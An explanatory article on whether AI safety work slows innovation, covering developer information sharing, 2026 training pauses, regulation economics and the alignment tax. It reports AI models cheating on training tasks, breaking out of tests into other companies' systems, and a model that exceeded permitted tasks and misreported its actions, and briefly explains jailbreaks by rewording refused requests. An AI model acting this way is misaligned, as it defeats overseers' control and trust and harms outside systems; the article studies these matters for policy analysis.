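# AI Safety and Innovation in Industry, and Information Sharing Among Developers

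## What do safety, innovation and information sharing mean in the AI industry?

A small number of companies, known in the industry as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and software, analyse images and carry out long tasks for their users. Each company pays for work to keep its models from doing harm, and competes with the others to release better models and sell them to more people. The companies disagree about whether safety work slows a company down or helps it. They also have to decide how much to tell one another about the attacks they see, the flaws they find and the accidents they have. Discussions of both questions easily become confused because "safety", "innovation" and "sharing" can each mean several things.

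The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind) and Meta. With Microsoft and Amazon, they make up the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit founded in 2023. The Forum asks applicants for evidence that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to its *Membership* page. In May 2026, its six members did not include SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, the chip company Nvidia, or any Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek. SpaceX and Nvidia did sign the White House's 2026 accord on AI controls, alongside Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

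### Safety and security

An AI system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, through either misuse or malfunction. It is secure if it withstands technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of its code. Both definitions come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from causing harm or stops people from misusing it. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it.

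Some cases are clearly about safety or clearly about security. A chatbot that gives a patient wrong medical advice has a safety problem, with no attacker involved. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, has breached the developer's security even if the stolen copy never harms anyone.

Researchers differ on how to distinguish AI safety from AI security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, complain that people use the two words interchangeably, and propose to distinguish them by intention. Safety deals with harm that nobody meant, and security with harm that an adversary sets out to cause. Their example is a message sent from one person to another. Noise on the line may garble it, and a checksum (a short number computed from the text) lets the recipient notice. A checksum is useless against someone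 who alters the message on purpose, even if the damage is identical, because she can compute a new one for the altered text. To protect against deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

Under that scheme, deliberate misuse counts as security rather than safety. Bengio and colleagues include it under safety. Their usage is more convenient for arguments about what safety costs a company, since the same refusal training and filters often protect against both misuse and malfunction.

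A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, is both a safety problem and a security problem. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with building a weapon. A user whose request is refused rewords it so that the model no longer treats it as one to refuse, and gets the instructions. Nobody has broken into a server or stolen a file, but the episode has the elements that Lin and colleagues look for in a security problem. An adversary exploits a weakness to use something of value, here the model's own abilities, for his own purposes. It is also a safety failure, because someone who wants to use dangerous information now has it.

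A model can do well on ordinary safety tests and still give unsafe answers under attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with publicly downloadable weights. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% when they applied known jailbreak techniques to the same requests, though three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Cybersecurity firms have long routinely shared data about attacks, so a developer that treats a jailbreak as a security flaw has an established practice to copy.

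### Three senses of innovation

"Innovation" in AI can mean a more capable model, a better product, or wider adoption. A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell gives an example in which a company trains a new language model, someone uses it to build a better legal research tool, and law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. AI as Normal Technology, an essay and newsletter by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes these three stages, building on the economics of how technologies spread. It calls them invention, innovation and diffusion, so only the second is innovation in the strict sense. Everyday usage is looser, and a complaint that a rule "slows innovation" may refer to any of the three.

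In practice, the stages can advance separately. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan warns that testing a model does not show whether the products made from it are useful. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, disappointed many people who had expected a leap in capability, but it could switch automatically between models, including the slower "thinking" kind. Thinking models had been available for nearly a year, but hardly anyone used them. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically with the switch. The gain was therefore in the product and in adoption. OpenAI also sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit its models into their work, which is almost entirely an adoption effort.

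A safety measure can slow innovation in one of these senses and help it in another. For example, a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens leaves the model as capable as before. It makes the product worse for a virologist whose legitimate question it blocks, and the engineers who built it could have used those weeks to work on something customers would notice. Yet the filter may be what lets the company release the model at all, and what persuades a hospital to let its staff use it. Something similar happened in 2025, when, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also hold that misuse and malfunctions erode trust and impede adoption, which is plausible, though how large the effect is remains a separate question. Postponing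 a training run until the developer has tightened its security delays the next model without affecting today's products.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI both arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so society need not worry so much about how fast capabilities improve. This fits most everyday harms, but an incident in 2026 shows that safety work is also needed before a product is released. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) reports that during an internal test at OpenAI, models, including one that OpenAI had not yet released, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

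### What a developer could tell a rival

AI developers learn many things that their rivals would like to know. Some are flaws in models, such as a working jailbreak or a way to plant corrupted examples in training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Anyone who knows of such a flaw can repair it or exploit it. Others are threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attacker, such as a network address or a pattern of account activity, that other firms can look for in their own records.

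Unlike flaws, dangerous capabilities appear when a model works as designed. Developers might find in testing that a new model can give real help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, or can act for long periods without supervision. A rival about to finish a similarly capable model would want to run the same test. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists the kinds of information its members have agreed to exchange: vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern".

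Developers can also share information about incidents, in which an AI system did harm or someone misused it, and near misses, which stopped short of that. The sequence of events is the useful part. In the Hugging Face case, according to OpenAI, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in network software, gained wider permissions, and then reached a machine with internet access. Another developer that runs similar tests could check whether each of those steps is possible in its own set-up. Incidents are also the most embarrassing kind of information to share, because customers, regulators and courts may take an interest in them.

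Defensive methods include filter designs, sets of test questions, and training examples that teach a model to refuse. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* set out plans to develop and share material that would help the wider industry but is too sensitive to publish. Publishing it could pose an information hazard, the risk that true information does harm when it reaches people who would misuse it. Because of this risk, Maple and colleagues withheld their benchmark's attack prompts and kept the underlying evidence for auditors and trusted researchers to inspect.

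The last kind of information is commercial, and includes prices, release dates, customer lists and the training methods that make a model more capable. Rivals do not need this information to protect anyone, and exchanging it is the kind of conduct antitrust law is meant to prevent. But safety information and commercial information can overlap. For example, a warning that next month's model can find software flaws unaided is safety information, but it also reveals when the model will be released and what it can do.

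### Sharing, reporting and response

People who write about AI policy often conflate information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes them. Information sharing is the ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of safety and security knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that a defined event has occurred, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the event and recovering from it.

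| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, ahead of any particular event | After the event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among all the participants | Typically from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

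A single incident can call for response, sharing and reporting. For example, a developer's monitoring team might notice a group of accounts using a new jailbreak to write malicious software. The team responds by closing the accounts and repairing the filter. It shares the jailbreak and the pattern of account activity with other developers so that they can look for the same people. If the group has already used the software against a power company, and the law makes that reportable, the developer must also report it to the authority before the deadline. The other developers need technical detail quickly and have little use for a legal account of who was at fault, while the authority needs to know what happened and how serious it was.

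The distinction between voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting matters most for near misses. Many of them will fall below the threshold for a legal report, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit them better. It also warns that a company will hold back if taking part in a sharing group can by itself trigger a duty to report. The Forum speaks for companies that would have to comply with reporting laws and so have an interest in keeping those laws narrow. Even so, a firm that expects a penalty for candour has a reason to keep quiet. In slides of the same title (2026) for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

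### Rivals with the same attackers

The frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to keep things from one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement that year saying, according to The Decoder's summary, that every company faces pressure not to slow down on its own. But the developers also face the same attackers and copyists. Someone whom OpenAI blocks can try Google the same afternoon, and some jailbreaks written for one model work on others. In adversarial distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model, against that company's terms, to reproduce its abilities cheaply. OpenAI, Anthropic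 and Google have been sharing information through the FMF to detect such attempts, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* (2026). OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of the practice, and US officials reportedly estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars a year, though that figure rests on one anonymous source. Copies may lack the original's safeguards, so the developers have a safety reason to prevent copying as well as a commercial one.

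These companies and the governments that oversee them must consider whether safety work slows innovation, and in which sense of the word. They must also consider how much rivals should tell one another about attacks, flaws and incidents, given what they stand to lose by it. The industry's answer to the first question came from the Frontier Model Forum, which declared when Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 that safer AI would be more useful to society. That may well be true, but the firm that pays for safety work does not always benefit from it. If five firms each pay to discover the same jailbreak, safety costs the industry more than if one firm finds it and tells the other four. Sharing knowledge may lower what each firm pays for a given level of safety, which would reduce the temptation to skimp on it when a rival is close behind.

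## Does safety help or hinder innovation across a firm and an industry?

People mean several different things when they say that safety helps or hinders innovation, and they have different reasons for saying it. Some are talking about safety work inside a company, and others about laws that bind every company. A person can consistently favour the safety work and oppose the laws.

### How safety might help

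The most familiar argument is that customers adopt products they trust. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI because no customer asks for a less safe product. The British government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) similarly listed greater public trust among its policy aims. If trust does affect sales, it probably matters most to businesses, because a business that lets a model work on its customers' records has more to lose from a malfunction than someone who asks for a recipe.

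Safety problems can also delay a product. In 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that frequently saves screenshots so that users can search them later. After security researchers showed how easily malicious software could read the stored data, Microsoft pulled the feature days before its planned release, and most customers did not get it until April 2025. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it prepared a model with advanced hacking abilities for release, applies the same reasoning to more dangerous systems. It argues that people will benefit from such models only if developers can align and control them.

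Clear rules might help too, since a company that knows what the law will require can plan for it. The British paper made "reducing regulatory uncertainty" an explicit aim. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Union to postpone parts of its AI Act for two years, citing unclear and overlapping rules. But they also wanted the rules to be simpler, and even a clear rule can be expensive to follow.

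The remaining argument is that one company's accident brings restrictions on the whole industry. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require AI companies in general to keep the means to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a news article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But it is only a bill, and regulators can single out the company at fault. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded. The accident harmed Waymo less than this argument would predict, perhaps because regulators could easily tell the two companies' records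 apart.

### How safety might get in the way

Safety work uses people, computing power and time that a company could spend on something else. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from new security requirements, and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) being monitored. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, and its product teams paused work on most new features. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

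Investors and smaller firms object to safety rules more often than to safety work. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some executives who call for AI regulation stand to profit from it because it would protect them from start-ups and free software. In 2024 more than a hundred AI start-ups joined the investor Y Combinator in opposing SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They argued that the law should punish people who misuse a model, not the people who develop it.

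J. D. Vance, the US vice president, made many of these objections at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The speech's best-known line was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He asked his audience to be suspicious when a large incumbent requests safety regulation, and to consider whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. As evidence he cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal data. He argued that it leaves smaller firms facing endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some have blocked European users as a result.

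Most of the speech concerned government regulation, though that line sounds like an attack on all safety work. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving opinion piece, notes Vance's caveat that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, took the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to limit AI's risks. American business groups and free-market researchers welcomed the speech. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised the move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue, and R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* endorsed "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies without asking first.

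Vance also credited America's open regulatory environment for the country's lead in AI investment, and predicted that the United States would receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion to be spent on AI worldwide in 2028. But the country also has the deepest venture capital market and the largest cloud companies, so its lead is poor evidence for the effect of regulation.

Developers worry that a cautious company will fall behind its rivals. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and its explanation focused on what happens when a single developer pauses. Six months later, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to set its pace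 together. Anthropic presents safety as good business, but it also accepts that safety and speed sometimes conflict, since it defined pacing within a firm as putting safety before speed "when the two are in tension".

### Do people adopt what they trust?

Many people use AI without trusting it, even though they say in surveys that they care about trust. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% used AI regularly. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, people had become less trusting and more worried while adoption grew. We would not expect this pattern if adoption simply depended on trust, though adoption might have grown faster if trust had held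 up.

Programmers show the same gap between use and trust. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% the year before, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and only 33% trusted it. An unreliable tool is still worth having for programmers because they can run the code and see whether it works. A nurse who asks a model about a dose has no such quick check, so trust probably matters more to her.

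Both surveys asked people to describe their own behaviour, so even the figures on use are self-reported. Usage logs, purchases and cancelled contracts would be more direct evidence of behaviour. The limited evidence of this kind suggests that convenience has a large effect. GPT-5's automatic switching got many more people to use "thinking" models without requiring them to trust the models more.

The incidents of 2026 could provide a better test. If business customers buy on trust, more of OpenAI's than usual should have left after July. A researcher would need the companies' sales records and would have to account for price and quality, since a customer who left in August may have found a better model. Trust may also work as a threshold. Many large companies require a security review before they sign with a software supplier, and a supplier that passes gains little from being even safer.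 Safety work would then increase sales only up to the level that buyers check, which could be well below the level that a frontier model needs.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped or slowed some of their work several times in 2026. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI paused after the break-in at Hugging Face in July and again after a smaller escape in September. Anthropic had begun pausing earlier, when it found that its models were learning to cheat on training tasks. The dates and durations below come from the two companies' own posts, from Rai, and from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

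| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or undid | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Part of a training run for Mythos Preview, after signs of cheating | Three days of training lost |
| April | Anthropic | All changes to the tasks and tools used in reinforcement learning | About a month |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Most new product features | Until each team met set security goals |
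| After the July incidents | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest planned run |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

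These setbacks were real but limited. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's smaller training runs and tests continued during the summer pause, as did other research and customer-facing products. The September pause followed an incident on 20 September, so it lasted eleven days at most. MacRumors (2026) reported that a version of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, was reaching ChatGPT's paying customers by 23 November. Still, it was an awkward time to fall behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

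GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safety problem that kept a company from releasing a product. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. In testing, it sometimes went beyond the task it had permission for and did not always accurately report what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. But it was also less inclined to give up when a task became hard, an improvement customers would notice. Persistence makes a model more useful but also more likely to do something it shouldn't, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between a more persistent model and one that stays within its authority.

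It is tempting to conclude from all this that safety work pays for itself. Suppose that a programme of safety work costs a company C, that an incident would cost it L, and that the programme lowers the probability of an incident from p₀ to p₁. The programme pays for itself if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

The pauses of 2026 give some idea of L, but they are almost no help in estimating how far any particular programme would have lowered the probability of an incident. To take invented figures, if an incident costs a company $100 million and a programme costs $20 million, the programme has to cut that probability by more than 20 percentage points before the company comes out ahead. Neither developer has published what its pauses cost in money. L covers only the company's own losses, so harm to an outside company such as Hugging Face counts only if the developer has to pay for it or loses business over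 it.

Anthropic's year shows why the missing number is hard to estimate. The company began its security drive in April, before the incidents, and spent heavily on it. During the month-long freeze, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments, the set-ups of tasks and tools in which models practise, for problems such as rewards that a model could win by cheating. Yet in July the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The drive had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic's large safety budget did not prevent a pause, because the company had spent much of the money on other weaknesses.

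Anthropic suspects that the work prevented something worse, and has some experimental evidence for this. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and no production model misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that cleaning up training environments makes models behave better, but it doesn't show whether the month was worth it financially. There is also no developer without incidents to use as a comparison, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had a model break into another company's systems during tests that year.

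It is also unclear whether the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra counts for or against safety work. An advocate of safety work would blame the model's failings and say that better alignment would have avoided the delay. A sceptic would blame OpenAI's own standard, without which the model would have reached customers in October. Nobody can settle this without knowing what would have happened after an October release, and nobody knows that. If the model had gone on to damage a customer's systems, the delay was the smaller loss.

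### What environmental rules did to innovation

Other industries have been subject to safety and environmental rules for much longer, and economists have measured some of the effects. Much of this research starts from the Porter hypothesis, which Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde set out in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). They argued that well-designed environmental standards can push companies to innovate, and that the savings from those innovations can exceed the cost of complying. This challenged the usual assumption that companies already take every profitable opportunity, which would mean that a new constraint can only cost them money.

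Porter and van der Linde relied on case studies. When the law forced Raytheon, an electronics company, to stop cleaning circuit boards with ozone-depleting chemicals, the company found a reusable cleaning agent that lowered its costs and improved quality. They also cited a study of 29 chemical plants in which only one of 181 changes made to prevent waste had raised net costs. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same journal that one can always find such cases, and that they do not show what regulation does on average. Managers pick the waste-saving projects that look profitable, so one would expect most of the changes at the chemical plants to have been profitable.

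In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer compared US manufacturing industries with themselves over time, using data from the 1970s to 1991. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 1%, its research spending later rose by about 0.15% on average, but its number of patents did not change detectably. Companies may have put the extra research into compliance and produced little worth patenting.

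Paul Lanoie and colleagues then tested the links from regulation to innovation and from innovation to profit in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (2011), using a survey of about 4,200 factories in seven industrialised countries. Stricter policy went with more environmental research, and that research went with better business performance. But the direct cost of the policy was larger than this gain, so the factories were worse off overall. The survey relied on managers' own judgements of regulatory strictness and business performance, which makes it weaker evidence than company accounts would be.

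The later tests therefore support a modest version of the hypothesis, that regulation leads companies to do more research of a certain kind, but not the stronger version, that it also makes them richer. Society may still be better off overall, because cleaner air benefits people outside the company.

### Do rules favour large companies?

France provides an unusually clear test of how regulation affects smaller firms, because many of its labour rules, such as the requirement to set up a works council, begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen combined records of French firms with their patents. They found that the share of firms that innovate, which normally rises with size, dropped sharply just below the threshold. They also found that firms usually innovate more when demand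 grows in their export markets, but that those with just under 50 employees responded much less.

The likely reason is that a successful invention makes a firm grow, and a firm of 48 people that grows has to take on the new obligations. The three economists estimated that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5% on profit and lower innovation across the economy by 5% to 6%, though the economy-wide estimate depends on their model as well as the data. These were labour rules, not product-safety rules, so the percentages do not carry over to AI, but the mechanism might. California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI safety, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares start-ups, which answers part of Vance's complaint, and few companies are close enough to the threshold for it to discourage them from growing.

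Some evidence supports Vance's example, the GDPR. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the regulation drove out about a third of existing apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Because the study compares one store before and after the law, other changes during those years could account for some of the drop.

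Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined the claim about incumbents more directly in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Vance was right that a rule can favour incumbents, but he didn't mention in his speech that the advantage might be temporary.

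### Liability and the direction of innovation

Companies also have to consider the risk of being sued. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied how changes in that risk affect invention, mainly in medical technology, where patents and product approvals provide a good record. Their results differ by setting.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) examines medical implants. Around 1990, jaw implants made by a company called Vitek began to fail in large numbers. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont and other suppliers saw that a tiny market exposed them to enormous claims, and stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants then fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting on plastics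 did not change significantly, so most of the harm to innovation fell on companies further down the supply chain. In 1998 Congress passed a law that shields suppliers of implant materials from most such claims.

CT scanners, which use X-rays to make images of the inside of the body, had a very different history. In late 2009, newspapers reported that more than 200 patients at a Los Angeles hospital had received about eight times the intended dose of radiation. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), Galasso and Luo compared radiation devices with other medical devices before and after the reports. After the reports, there were more patents for technology that reduces or controls the dose, and manufacturers brought more new products to market. Hospitals had become more worried about radiation, which created demand for these products.

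The same economists found a related effect in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017). After some US states limited what patients could win from doctors and hospitals in malpractice suits, inventors in those states patented fewer medical devices, particularly in fields where patients sue most often. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits have less reason to pay for devices that make mistakes less likely.

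Rules and liability can therefore change what companies invent as well as how much. The plastics suppliers could do little to make jaw implants safer and earned almost nothing from them, so they left the market. Scanner makers could reduce the radiation dose, and their customers would pay for the improvement. Aghion and colleagues found that labour rules in France also affected the kind of innovation, discouraging small improvements but not the most original inventions. A total patent count doesn't show this difference, yet people arguing about whether regulation "slows innovation" usually rely on a total of this kind.

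A developer of AI models is in some ways closer to the makers of scanners, because it can change how its model behaves and earns a great deal from selling access. A volunteer who maintains free software that an AI company builds into its product is more like the suppliers of plastic. A law that made the volunteer liable for the product's failures could drive away useful work without making anything safer. SB 1047's opponents worried about a similar problem for developers of free models, who cannot control what others do with a model once it is public.

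The pauses of 2026 also changed what developers worked on. Anthropic built software that detects when a model is trying to escape from a test and blocks the attempt before the model can act. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own restricted environments, and The Straits Times reports that they found previously unknown flaws there. One was a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool widely used on the web, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions. Measured only by the number of new models, OpenAI's September pause would count as lost time, even though it led to a safer tool for everyone who uses Brotli.

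## What do safety measures cost a model, and what do they add?

Researchers can measure a safeguard's effect on a single model more easily than a pause's cost to a company, because they can test the model with and without the safeguard. The difference is the alignment tax, the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer. Sometimes the safer model is also more capable, which makes the tax negative.

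### Measuring the alignment tax

A safeguard can make a model worse at its work, increase the computing each answer takes, or lead the model to refuse harmless requests. Each effect needs its own measure.

Researchers measure lost ability with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. If a model scores S₀ before safety training and S₁ afterwards, then

points lost = S₀ − S₁.

*SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, defines the tax this way but counts it as zero when the score stays the same or rises. Keeping the negative values is more informative because they show that the training raised the score.

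For computing, let C₀ be the average amount that the model alone needs to answer a query, and C₁ the amount it needs with the safeguard running. Then

extra computing (%) = 100 × (C₁ − C₀) / C₀.

For refusals, suppose that a test contains H harmless requests, and that the system refuses F₀ of them without the safeguard and F₁ with it. Then

extra refusals (%) = 100 × (F₁ − F₀) / H.

Somebody has to decide which requests are harmless before counting them, and this can be hard. A question about how much of a pesticide is fatal could come from a worried farmer or a poisoner.

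The three results are in different units, so they cannot be added together. Safety training can lower a model's scores but usually adds little computing per query, while a separate filter does not change the model's abilities but needs extra computing. A study that reports only one of the three results can therefore make a safeguard seem to have no downside.

### Training on human preferences

In the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. This gives it many abilities but doesn't train it to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the model replied with three more writing exercises in French.

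The researchers changed this behaviour in three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 so that its answers scored higher. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

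The contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at all three sizes the researchers trained. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. At the largest size, they chose InstructGPT's answer over GPT-3's 85% of the time. InstructGPT also did better on some measures of safety. On tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

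The results for toxic language were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% less of it than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training had mainly made the model better at following instructions, which makes it safer only when the user has good intentions.

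InstructGPT also showed an alignment tax, doing worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), French-to-English translation, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Ouyang and colleagues worried that such a tax gives people a reason to use unaligned models. They reduced the losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. The improved version beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three tests. Alignment training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

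InstructGPT had no specific training to avoid harm. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that added this training. In one task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In another, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the worse of the two. The researchers then trained models of several sizes on both sets of choices.

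Bai and colleagues found that the tax depended on the size of the model. Small models had "severe 'alignment taxes'", with lower scores on a wide variety of tests after training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt had no worked examples, and about the same when it had some. The training also made models already specialised in code better at programming. A likely reason is that large models are less prone to forget old skills when they learn new ones. Bai and colleagues warned that experiments on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

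Their results still show a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. A reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness did worse than chance at predicting judgements of harm, and vice versa. This makes sense because a flat refusal is harmless but useless. Larger reward models were better at handling both kinds of judgement together. But the seven benchmarks used for the main result test knowledge, reading and common sense, so a model could do well on all of them and still refuse too many reasonable requests.

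### The tax on reasoning models

Later experiments on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have been less encouraging. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models first to reason and then to be safe. The reasoning training made the models more likely to give harmful answers. The safety training corrected this but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks.

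The researchers compared two sets of safety examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. DirectRefusal made the models safer but reduced their accuracy more. Accuracy fell even in DeepSeek-32B, which is well above the size at which Bai and colleagues had found a gain. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and the researchers suspected that this familiar material might do less damage to DeepSeek-32B's reasoning. However, DeepSeek-32B also gained less safety from SafeChain than the other models did.

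*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) follows up this suspicion. It attributes most of the damage to safety examples written in a style unlike the model's own, which the model learns along with the refusals. It proposes rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output. With DirectRefusal, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher after training on rewritten examples than after ordinary training. Ten examples were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests effectively, so it probably had most of the necessary knowledge already. If so, developers who train on thousands of examples in a foreign style may be reducing reasoning accuracy with training that is mostly unnecessary.

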